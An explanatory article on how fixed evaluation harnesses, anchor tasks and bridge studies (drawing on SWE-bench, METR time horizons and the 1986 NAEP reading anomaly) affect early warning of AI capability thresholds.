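# Fixed harnesses and anchor tasks as early warning of AI capability thresholds

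## What is held fixed, and how a trend can warn

AI developers, governments and independent research groups measure what AI models can do by giving them tasks and scoring the results. When each new model scores higher than the last, an observer can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach some ability that matters, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. But scores also depend on the tasks, the software through which a model acts, the amount of text it may produce and the scoring method, all of which evaluators change. One proposal is to keep everything except the model the same from one generation to the next, to isolate the model's contribution. Similarly, some school tests reuse questions unchanged from earlier tests. Questions or tasks that testers keep unchanged to compare results over time are called anchor tasks.

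Whether a trend built like this can warn of a dangerous ability before models acquire it depends on what is held fixed. Even a single software task involves many things to hold constant.

### One task from prompt to grade

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule), from real repairs to public software. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and made at least one failing test pass. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A later selection, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that software developers checked for clarity and fair grading.

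One of the 500 tasks concerns sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, use it to show how simple many of the tasks are. The annotators expected an experienced engineer to need under 15 minutes, and the human repair touched five lines. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark on new models, and its *SWE-bench Verified* documentation describes how such a task proceeds.

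The model receives a prompt containing the bug report, a description of the code repository and the available tools, the number of tokens it may use, and an instruction not to change the tests. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) The model replies with reasoning and an action, such as a command that searches the code for the faulty function. A language model only produces text, so a separate program runs the command in a sealed Linux environment with no network connection. The program returns the output and the number of tokens left. This cycle repeats until the model submits its repair or exceeds the token limit, and the program then takes the code as it stands.

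The harness, often called a scaffold, is the program that lets a model act as an agent over many steps. It comprises the prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. The token budget is a separate choice. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per task for reading new text and writing, and a further 20 million for re-reading stored text. The second allowance is used up faster than its size suggests, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so consumption grows with the square of the number of steps.

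A script scores each task without a human judge. It applies the model's changes and runs tests from the original project. The task is solved only if every test that failed because of the bug now passes and every test that passed before still passes. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

A harness can be much smaller than Epoch AI's. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes one whose central loop takes about 100 lines of code. In the version Gulati describes, the only tool is the command line, and the model must put its command in a marked block. If a reply doesn't contain exactly one such block, the harness runs nothing and returns an error message. A model can therefore waste effort, or even fail a task it understands, because of how it formats its answers. Brand and Denain saw a similar problem with a different harness, where some models often failed to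 call the tools they had and the run then counted as a failure.

### The score as an equation

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes these dependences as an equation. With the subscripts simplified, it reads:

Y = h(θ; b, v, p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ (theta) is the model's ability on the date of the test. The letters after the semicolon describe the test conditions: the benchmark b, its version v, the prompting and harness p, the budget r, and the judge or scoring procedure j. The function h turns ability into a score under those conditions, and ε is error, including luck. Costa does not estimate the equation from data and allows that θ may be several abilities rather than one. The equation helps keep track of assumptions, because anyone who reads a trend in Y as a trend in θ is also assuming something about every other term.

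A little algebra shows what the assumption is. Let s stand for all five conditions together. An evaluator tests an old model with ability θ₁ under setup s₁ and a new model with ability θ₂ under setup s₂. Leaving error aside, the change in score splits into two parts:

Y₂ − Y₁ = [h(θ₂; s₁) − h(θ₁; s₁)] + [h(θ₂; s₂) − h(θ₂; s₁)]

The first bracket is the new model's advantage under the old setup. The second is how much the new setup adds to the new model's score. A graph of published results shows only the sum. The second bracket is zero if the setup has not changed; otherwise, evaluators must measure it and subtract it from the sum. They can measure it directly with a bridge study, in which they give the same test-takers the old and new versions of a test.

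Epoch AI faced this problem in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, environment and token limits together and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models with the new setup and now shows only the newer results by default. Anyone who joined the two series into one line would have mistaken the upgrade for progress in AI. The SWE-bench team similarly warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the small harness Gulati describes are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 receives commands through a structured interface instead of extracting them from the model's text.

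The second bracket contains θ₂, the ability of the new model. So a correction measured on old models applies to new ones only if the change of setup helps both equally. Often it does not. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give the example of a harness that makes models check their own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They split the variation in scores into a part due to models, a part due to harnesses and a remainder due to particular pairings, called the model-harness interaction. Where this interaction is large, changing the harness alters the gaps between models or even their order.

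Keeping a test fixed also has limits. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a large gain in ability near the top may produce only a small gain in score. Tasks can also drift, which means that their effect changes while their wording stays the same. For example, a task becomes easier if its answer leaks into the text on which developers train new models. Evaluators must eventually add harder tasks, and they then need linking, which uses shared tasks or shared test-takers to put scores from different versions on one scale. The mathematics for linking comes from educational testing.

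### Thresholds and lead time

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define such thresholds in their safety policies, and that reaching one triggers tighter security and deployment controls. Regulators have also used a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. Some thresholds stay vague until late. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), kept a separate list of worrying capabilities for which the company could not yet specify either the threshold or the safeguards.

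Developers want notice before a model crosses a capability threshold because safeguards take time to build and test. Measurement also takes time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A developer who waits until a model tests above the threshold already has that model. The useful quantity is the lead time, the interval between a trend's warning and the crossing.

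METR's own measure makes a convenient example. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Suppose the current horizon is C hours and doubles every D months. After t months it will be C × 2^(t/D). The crossing comes after L months, when this expression equals the threshold T:

C × 2^(L/D) = T

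Dividing by C and taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

L = D × log₂(T / C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by the doubling time D gives the lead time in months. If the horizon is now 10 hours, the threshold is 40 hours and D is 4 months, two doublings remain and the lead time is 8 months.

Now suppose that a better harness, already available, would bring the same model to 20 hours. Then only one doubling remains, and the true lead time is 4 months rather than 8. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a given test and the best it could do with better prompting, tools, budget or further training. If the true level is k times the measured one, the gap shortens the lead time by D × log₂ k months, however far away the threshold is.

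Even with a good harness, the current level can be too uncertain for the calculation to be useful. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the same 40-hour threshold and 4-month doubling time, the central estimate gives about 7 months of warning and the low end almost 12, while at the high end the model crossed the threshold nearly three months ago. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks in METR's set, which models had nearly saturated. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable, so a 40-hour threshold would be well beyond the range the set could reliably measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities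 relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

The growth rate looks steadier than the level. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, a 10% error in D shifts the warning by about three weeks, and a 2.3-fold error in C shifts it by almost five months. The check did not vary the harness, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, which might alter the doubling time.

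A constant doubling time D is itself an assumption. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached roughly 12 hours, a gain that would take five months at a 4-month doubling time. By early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The doubling time may also change along the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured on one stretch of the scale may therefore not hold on the next, even if the underlying ability grows evenly.

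The formula also needs the threshold in the same units as the measurement, and companies do not always supply one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises an Anthropic threshold that is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as the plausible cause. That definition does not specify a number of hours, so somebody would have to justify a conversion before a time-horizon trend could warn of the threshold.

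### Fixed and best-effort setups

The lead-time formula takes two measured inputs: how fast ability is growing (the doubling time D) and how high it is now (the current level C). Evaluators disagree about the setup partly because they care about different inputs.

In a fixed setup, the harness, tools, token budget and scoring stay constant while models change. This helps in measuring growth because a constant understatement cancels out. If the setup shows every model at half its true horizon, the ratio between successive models is still correct, and so is the doubling time. Some evidence suggests that changing the harness affects comparisons between systems less than it affects absolute scores. Ndzomga, as summarised in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), evaluated 33 harnesses and found that predictions of absolute scores got worse when the harness changed, while the rank order of systems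 stayed stable. A fixed setup also prevents the evaluators' own ingenuity from affecting the trend. The SWE-bench team runs all language models through one minimal harness for this reason, and makes general fixes without tuning it for higher scores.

The cancellation fails if the understatement grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran three successive models from each of two companies through one shared harness in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Newer models usually reached higher performance at large token budgets, so a test at one modest budget can understate them more and more. If true ability doubles every D months and the factor of understatement doubles every G months, the measured doubling time M satisfies 1/M = 1/D − 1/G. With D at 4 months and G at 12, M is 6 months, and the 8-month warning in the example appears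 to be 12 months, even if the measured level is correct today.

A best-effort setup is one that evaluators tune to each model to get the highest score it can reach. Its defenders argue that a threshold concerns what a model could do for someone who tries hard, so a low score from an ill-fitting harness is false reassurance. The effect of elicitation can be large. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with much more. A shared harness is not neutral between models either, because developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others, as Brand and Denain point out. METR therefore chooses a harness for each model on a small development set, fixes spurious failures there, and only then runs the larger test set, six times per task.

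Best-effort scores are hard to compare across models because the effort and skill behind them vary. An expert may spend a week on one model and a day on the next, or the evaluators may have become better at their job. Either difference affects the trend and can be mistaken for a change in the models' ability. Even a careful best-effort score is only a lower limit on ability, because a better harness may exist that the search did not find.

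Some evaluators try to get some of the benefits of both. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve. The upper end indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the lower end indicates what people with little money could. They caution that a model may still not show everything it can do in a shared setup. Epoch AI uses its own simple loop unless it states otherwise, and also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models.

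## School tests: the 1986 reading results and the method of common questions

School testers ran into the problem of changing setups long before AI evaluators did. One well-documented case is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that Congress requires and that has tracked what American students know since 1969. NAEP does not give individual students scores. In the 1980s it tested about 100,000 students aged 9, 13 and 17 and published an average for each age, so that readers could compare, for example, 17-year-olds in different years.

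### The 1986 results

In 1987 NAEP staff compiled the 1986 reading results and found that the average for 17-year-olds had fallen since 1984 by roughly two years of normal growth. Nine-year-olds had fallen less and 13-year-olds had risen slightly, according to Haertel (2016), *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*.

The staff doubted the result from the start, as Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. Scores in other subjects looked normal. When officials asked, test publishers and state testing offices said their own reading tests showed no similar drop. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". NAEP postponed publication and looked for a fault.

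There were many possible causes, because the staff had reused reading questions from 1984 but changed much else about the test. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out a plan with new definitions of the age groups, four subjects, and a single testing period in spring instead of three spread over the school year. The old reading questions also appeared at different places in the booklets and next to different questions.

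Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran NAEP, investigated first. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the design changes or estimate their effect from the data they had. In the score equation, they knew the sum of the change in students and the change in setup, but not the size of either.

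The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel. Most of the panel blamed the test's design and administration, according to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*. Students in 1986 took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and answered more questions about their background. The gap between weak and strong readers was much wider than in 1984, and the panel thought the changes might have hurt weaker students most. It also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds had been too high, because school reforms might have led more weak students to drop out.

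One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented. She argued that reading really had declined, partly because schools had moved away from teaching phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a drop.

### The 1988 bridge study

Settling the dispute required new data, so in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. If the samples represent the same population, any difference between their average scores beyond chance comes from the test version.

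Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, summarised the findings of *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). Reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The steep fall in the 1986 results had mostly come from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

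The explanation was incomplete. Zwick (1992) wrote that the drop resulted "in part" from changes in the order and context of the questions, and Haertel thinks the reasons may never be fully understood. NAEP still declined to publish the 1986 figures, so the official series for 17-year-olds, kept by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), goes from 289 in 1984 to 290 in 1988. The quick recovery is hard to reconcile with Chall's explanation, since a decline caused by years of poor teaching would probably have lasted longer.

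The correction also turned the slight rise among 13-year-olds into a slight decline. The new version had apparently lowered scores at ages 9 and 17 and raised them at 13, so no single adjustment would have worked for all three ages. AI evaluators have the same problem when a new harness helps some models more than others.

The explanation appeared in January 1990, almost four years after the students took the test. Until then, nobody could be sure how much reading had declined. If a trend in AI gives only months of warning, an investigation that long would finish after the threshold had passed.

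Zwick and colleagues drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. *Context Effects*, NCES's current guidance for analysts, says that questions that measure change should keep the same wording and appear in identical test forms, with the same timing and conditions.

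### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A change in question order can lower a national average because of the way NAEP turns answers into scores. Since its redesign in the 1980s NAEP has used item response theory, a family of models that predict how likely a person is to answer a given question correctly. One common version is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, controls how steeply P rises with ability. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time when a = 1 and 88% of the time when a = 2. Some versions add a term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

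Analysts at first know neither the test takers' abilities nor the questions' difficulties. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a standard way to estimate both. Analysts begin with rough estimates of ability, such as the number of correct answers, and find the difficulties and discriminations that best fit the data. They then use those values to re-estimate the abilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. NAEP's version estimates the spread of ability in a whole group rather than a score for each student, because each student answers too few questions.

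The model assumes that only the student's ability and the question's own parameters affect the answer, so it leaves out position in the booklet, neighbouring questions and time pressure. Suppose that moving a set of questions makes each of them 0.1 units harder. An average student who used to answer a middling question correctly 50% of the time now succeeds 47.5% of the time. If analysts keep the old difficulties, the extra failures can only show up as lower ability, and the estimated average falls by 0.1 units.

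That would be a large error for NAEP. According to Haertel, nearly all reading scores lie between 100 and 400, so if one unit of ability is a standard deviation, it equals about 50 points. The error is then about 5 points, while the published averages for 17-year-olds from 1971 to 2008 span only 7 points, from 283 to 290.

### How shared questions link two tests

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination gives the same predictions.

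Analysts usually set the scale by giving the tested group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But if they do this separately for students tested in two different years, both groups average 0, which hides any progress between them. To measure that progress, analysts need some connection between the groups.

One solution is to give both groups some of the same questions. The groups may differ in ability and most of the questions may be new, provided that the shared ones, the anchors, have kept their meaning. The National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999) compares the task to converting temperatures. Fahrenheit and Celsius have different zeros and different units, and two points known on both scales, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, are enough to convert every other temperature. The conversion needs a shift and a stretch:

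θ_old = A × θ_new + B

A is the stretch and B is the shift. Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by A, so every predicted probability stays the same. Since the anchors have a difficulty on both scales, analysts can use them to find A and B:

A = (spread of old anchor difficulties) / (spread of new anchor difficulties)

B = (mean old difficulty) − A × (mean new difficulty)

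The spread here is the standard deviation. Other methods use the anchors' discriminations or their whole response curves to estimate the same two constants.

NAEP instead sets the constants using a group of students. Analysts first re-estimate the previous round's student results using the current round's scaling. They then choose the shift and stretch that bring those estimates back to the published results, and apply the same constants to the current students' results. NCES publishes a check for its 2012 assessment in *Comparison means and percentiles of 2008 scores and 2008 transformed provisional scores*. If the constants are right, the converted 2008 averages should match the original ones.

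### What one leaked anchor does

In a hypothetical example, three anchors each have a discrimination of 1 on both occasions, so the stretch A is also 1 and only the shift is unknown. The analysts have set each group's average ability to 0.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty if the third leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
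| Third | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Without a leak, each anchor is 0.4 units easier for the new group than it was for the old one. The questions are the same, so the new group must be more able. The shift is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, and the average new student is at 0.4 on the old scale.

Now suppose that the answer to the third question has leaked. An average student in the old group had a 29% chance of getting it right. The real gain in ability would have raised this to 38%, but the leak raises it to 67%, a difficulty of −0.7. The mean new difficulty becomes −0.6 and the shift becomes 0.8. The apparent rise in ability has doubled, although the real rise is unchanged.

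The analysts apply the same conversion to every new question, so they also record each one as 0.4 units harder than it is. The error carries over to later tests that use those questions as anchors.

Estimating the stretch as well makes the error in this example worse. The three old difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.7, while the new ones have a standard deviation of only 0.36 after the leak. The formula gives a stretch of 1.94 and puts the average new student at 1.36 instead of 0.4.

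A single leaked question causes less error when there are more anchors. The leak made the third question 1.2 units easier, which adds 1.2/3 = 0.4 to the shift. With 30 anchors, the same leak would add 0.04, or about two NAEP points. But if ten of the 30 leaked as badly, the error would be 0.4 again.

### Finding drift and choosing anchors

Testers look for drifting anchors by comparing the anchors with one another. They compute the link, convert each new difficulty to the old scale and subtract the old difficulty. For a sound anchor, the difference should be close to zero, within the error of the estimates. In the leaked example, the first two anchors appear to have become 0.4 harder and the third 0.8 easier. The third stands out, and once the analysts remove it and recompute the link, the remaining two agree exactly and the shift returns to 0.4.

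NAEP analysts do this routinely, excluding questions whose estimated parameters have changed a lot since earlier assessments, as Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. According to Haertel, they found in 1994 that three of 195 long-term reading questions functioned differently than before. They kept these questions in the test but treated them as new, so the three no longer affected the link.

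Kolen also repeats Zwick's example of a question that became easier without being leaked. The science question, about acid rain, appeared in four assessments between 1978 and 1988, and it became easier presumably because the news media had begun to cover the subject. Whether that counts as drift depends on what the test should measure. Students knew more about acid rain, but they had not become better at science in general. If analysts remove every question on which results improve unusually fast, they may also remove evidence of real progress.

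Another weakness of the comparison is that it detects only disagreement among the anchors. If all the anchors become easier by the same amount, the result looks exactly like a rise in ability. If most of them drift together, the sound ones look faulty. Kolen cites Harvey Goldstein's 1983 argument that, for this reason, testers should track gaps between groups, such as boys and girls, instead of absolute progress. NAEP nevertheless continued to report absolute progress.

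Anchors should also cover the test's full content and appear in a constant context, as Kolen recommends. *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) shows that fourth-graders made steady progress in number properties and operations on NAEP's mathematics test from 2003 to 2019, while declines in algebra, geometry and data pulled down the overall average in the later years. Anchors that covered only number skills would have shown progress while overall achievement was falling.

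Analysts can check whether a link is sound by recomputing it with only part of the population. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* gives the example of using only boys or only girls, which should produce the same conversion. In practice, the conversions match only when the two tests are very similar.

### When the test has to change

After the 1986 results, NAEP split into two assessments. The main assessment could follow changes in teaching, while the long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. But a test that never changes can become outdated. NAEP's first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds, from 1970, included calculating with a slide rule. By 2004 the science questions in the long-term assessment were so out of date that NAEP's governing board suspended that part. An unchanging test can also miss progress in material that schools have since started to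 teach, as *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) points out.

In 2004 NAEP revised the long-term reading and mathematics tests as well. It replaced some reading passages, removed "I don't know" as an answer, and gave students with disabilities and students still learning English the accommodations they needed, which allowed more of them to take part. It also dropped the tape recordings that had paced students through the questions. This time NAEP ran the old and new versions side by side from the start. The average reading scores, from NCES, were:

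| Age | 1999 | 2004, old version | 2004, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 212 | 219 | 216 |
| 13 | 259 | 259 | 257 |
| 17 | 288 | 285 | 283 |

The new version gave averages two or three points lower, partly because it included students whom the old one had left out. Even a difference that small can distort the trend. On the old version, 9-year-olds gained 7 points between 1999 and 2004, and 13-year-olds' scores were flat. Comparing the 1999 averages directly with those from the new version would have shown a gain of only 4 points at age 9 and a decline at age 13.

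NAEP needed a stronger design when it later moved from paper to digital devices. Ho distinguishes three levels of bridge study. A "bronze" bridge places some old questions in the new test. A "silver" bridge gives both complete versions at the second date, as NAEP did in 2004. A "gold" bridge gives both versions at both dates, and NAEP chose this design for the digital transition.

The second date matters because the effect of a device can change. Suppose that students at first score 4 points lower on tablets than on paper, but only 1 point lower two years later, once they are used to tablets. The tablet results would then show 3 points more progress than the paper results over those two years. A bridge at one date would miss this difference. A double bridge would detect it and leave two usable trends even if the versions cannot share a scale. NAEP kept its trend line through the change from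 paper to tablets, and Ho's plot of the mathematics results spans that change. The equivalent for AI would be to run both the old and the new harness on both the old and the new models.

Ho also argues against tying every new test to the original one. He compares NAEP to a consumer price index, which replaces rotary phones with mobile phones and still measures inflation. If testers retire old questions gradually, each test shares enough with its neighbours to measure change over any period of four to eight years. But each link between tests adds some error. For an early warning, recent tests may be enough to estimate the growth rate, but comparing today's level with a threshold set on an older version requires every link in between.

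### What changes when the test-takers are AI models

Organisations such as Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation build capability indexes on the same kind of item response model. These indexes cover far fewer AI systems than NAEP does students, and the systems are less independent of one another because a few companies produce most of the leading ones and successive versions often share data and training methods. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who applied this kind of model to AI systems that play video games, warn that the estimates may change when the set of systems or tasks changes.

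Costa found that two comparisons between old and new AI benchmarks rested on only seven and six shared systems. Detecting a 10% error in the stretch with reasonable confidence would take about 31 systems in the first case and 23 in the second, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Having so few shared systems also makes the boys-and-girls check difficult. An evaluator could compute one link from a single company's models and compare it with a link from everyone else's, but each would rest on only a few systems.

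Unlike NAEP, AI evaluators can give the old and new tests to the same test-taker, many times over, for as long as they have access to the model. NAEP compares equivalent groups because a student who takes the old test may remember it when taking the new one. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from a test unless the harness saves information between runs.

Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI evaluation. NAEP withholds the questions it intends to reuse and never reuses one it has published, but many AI benchmarks are public.

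NAEP also depends on students having little reason to prepare for it, since neither they nor their schools receive a score. Kolen reports Zwick's concern that if the stakes rose, widespread teaching to the test would threaten the long-term trend. AI developers advertise benchmark results and can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the anchors. This may make all the anchors easier at about the same rate, in which case comparing them with one another will not reveal the problem.

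## METR's time horizons: what happened when the tasks and software changed

In January 2026 METR changed its test much as NAEP had forty years earlier. It added, removed and repaired tasks while also moving to new software for running them. It tested some models on both versions and published each model's results.

### From human times to a horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR first hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a human time of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, which make up 29% of the current version, METR uses an expert's estimate. METR thinks its human times are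 probably too long, because people who do such work every day would already know the project.

Each model then attempts every task six times. Within one version of the test, all models get the same tasks and scoring, but METR chooses each model's harness from a few candidates, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, so the series is only partly fixed. METR checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens.

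For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is how many minutes the task takes a human. The constant β sets how much success falls each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve predicts 77% success on 32-minute tasks and 23% on 512-minute tasks.

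This is the item response formula from school testing, except that METR uses the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty, whereas NAEP's analysts work out a question's difficulty from students' answers. METR can therefore place a new task on the scale using only its human time, and in principle needs no anchor tasks to link two versions of the test. This assumes that a two-hour task in the new version is as hard for AI, on average, as a two-hour task in the old one.

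A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a simple statistical model that treats runs as independent. Six runs of one task are therefore much less informative than single runs of six different tasks, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on how many tasks in the suite are close to that length.

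### New tasks in version 1.1

Version 1.0 had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 and added 73 from an existing collection after they passed its quality checks, for a total of 228. It also updated 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. The usual reasons for removing or changing a task were a confusing description, a faulty scoring program or an easy way to score points without doing the work.

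The two versions share 155 tasks, but only 102 of these kept both their definition and their human completion time. These 102 anchor tasks make up 45% of the new suite. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31.

METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had one under version 1.0. Of the others, some were no longer publicly available, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the harness's tool handling, and several had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR ran two of the 14 on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them. An evaluator who wants to link versions later has to test old models while they are still available.

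METR's comparison gives both horizons, in minutes, for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, which are wide. But the horizons of the two oldest models fell and those of the five newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which is 21% shorter and means 26% faster growth. Gaps between neighbouring models also changed. In version 1.0, the November GPT-4 had a horizon more than one and a half times that of the March GPT-4, but in version 1.1 the two are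 practically equal.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old values for the three oldest models, which had no version 1.1 results. Those models have the most influence on the slope because they are at the far end of the line.

The choice of starting date affected the doubling time more than the change of tasks did. Under version 1.0, the doubling time was 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. Under version 1.1, it was 89 days for models released since 2024.

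If Claude Opus 4.5 is the current model and the threshold is 40 hours, the version 1.0 figures put the threshold log₂(2400/289) = 3.05 doublings away, at 165 days each, or about 504 days. The version 1.1 figures put it 2.91 doublings away, at 131 days each, or about 381 days. Moving to version 1.1 therefore shortens the warning by about four months. Roughly four-fifths of that reduction comes from the shorter doubling time and the rest from the higher starting level.

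METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It also explains that this is not very reassuring, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the version 1.0 tasks were still in the suite, so the two estimates should have been closer. METR thinks they differed because it had no rigid rule for selecting the added tasks, which came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so tasks with the same human time were not quite interchangeable.

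METR considered the change worthwhile. The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

### New software on the same tasks

Part of the shift might have come from the software. METR had run its tests on Vivaria, which it built in 2023, and it now moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The two differ in their harnesses, including the prompts. To measure what this change did by itself, METR ran five models under both programs on the version 1.0 tasks. It also ran three of them under both programs on the version 1.1 tasks. With the published version 1.1 result for Claude Opus 4.5 added, the horizons in minutes were:

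| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

This bridge study resembles the "gold" design that NAEP used for its move to tablets, since METR tested both older and newer models both ways. For each model, METR compared the success rates task by task. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the three Claude models from Anthropic showed no significant difference. METR took this as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts.

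METR found no clear explanation in the results for individual tasks. Average success was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but only three differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce in 82 comparisons. METR also examined the outlying tasks in detail and found nothing systematic.

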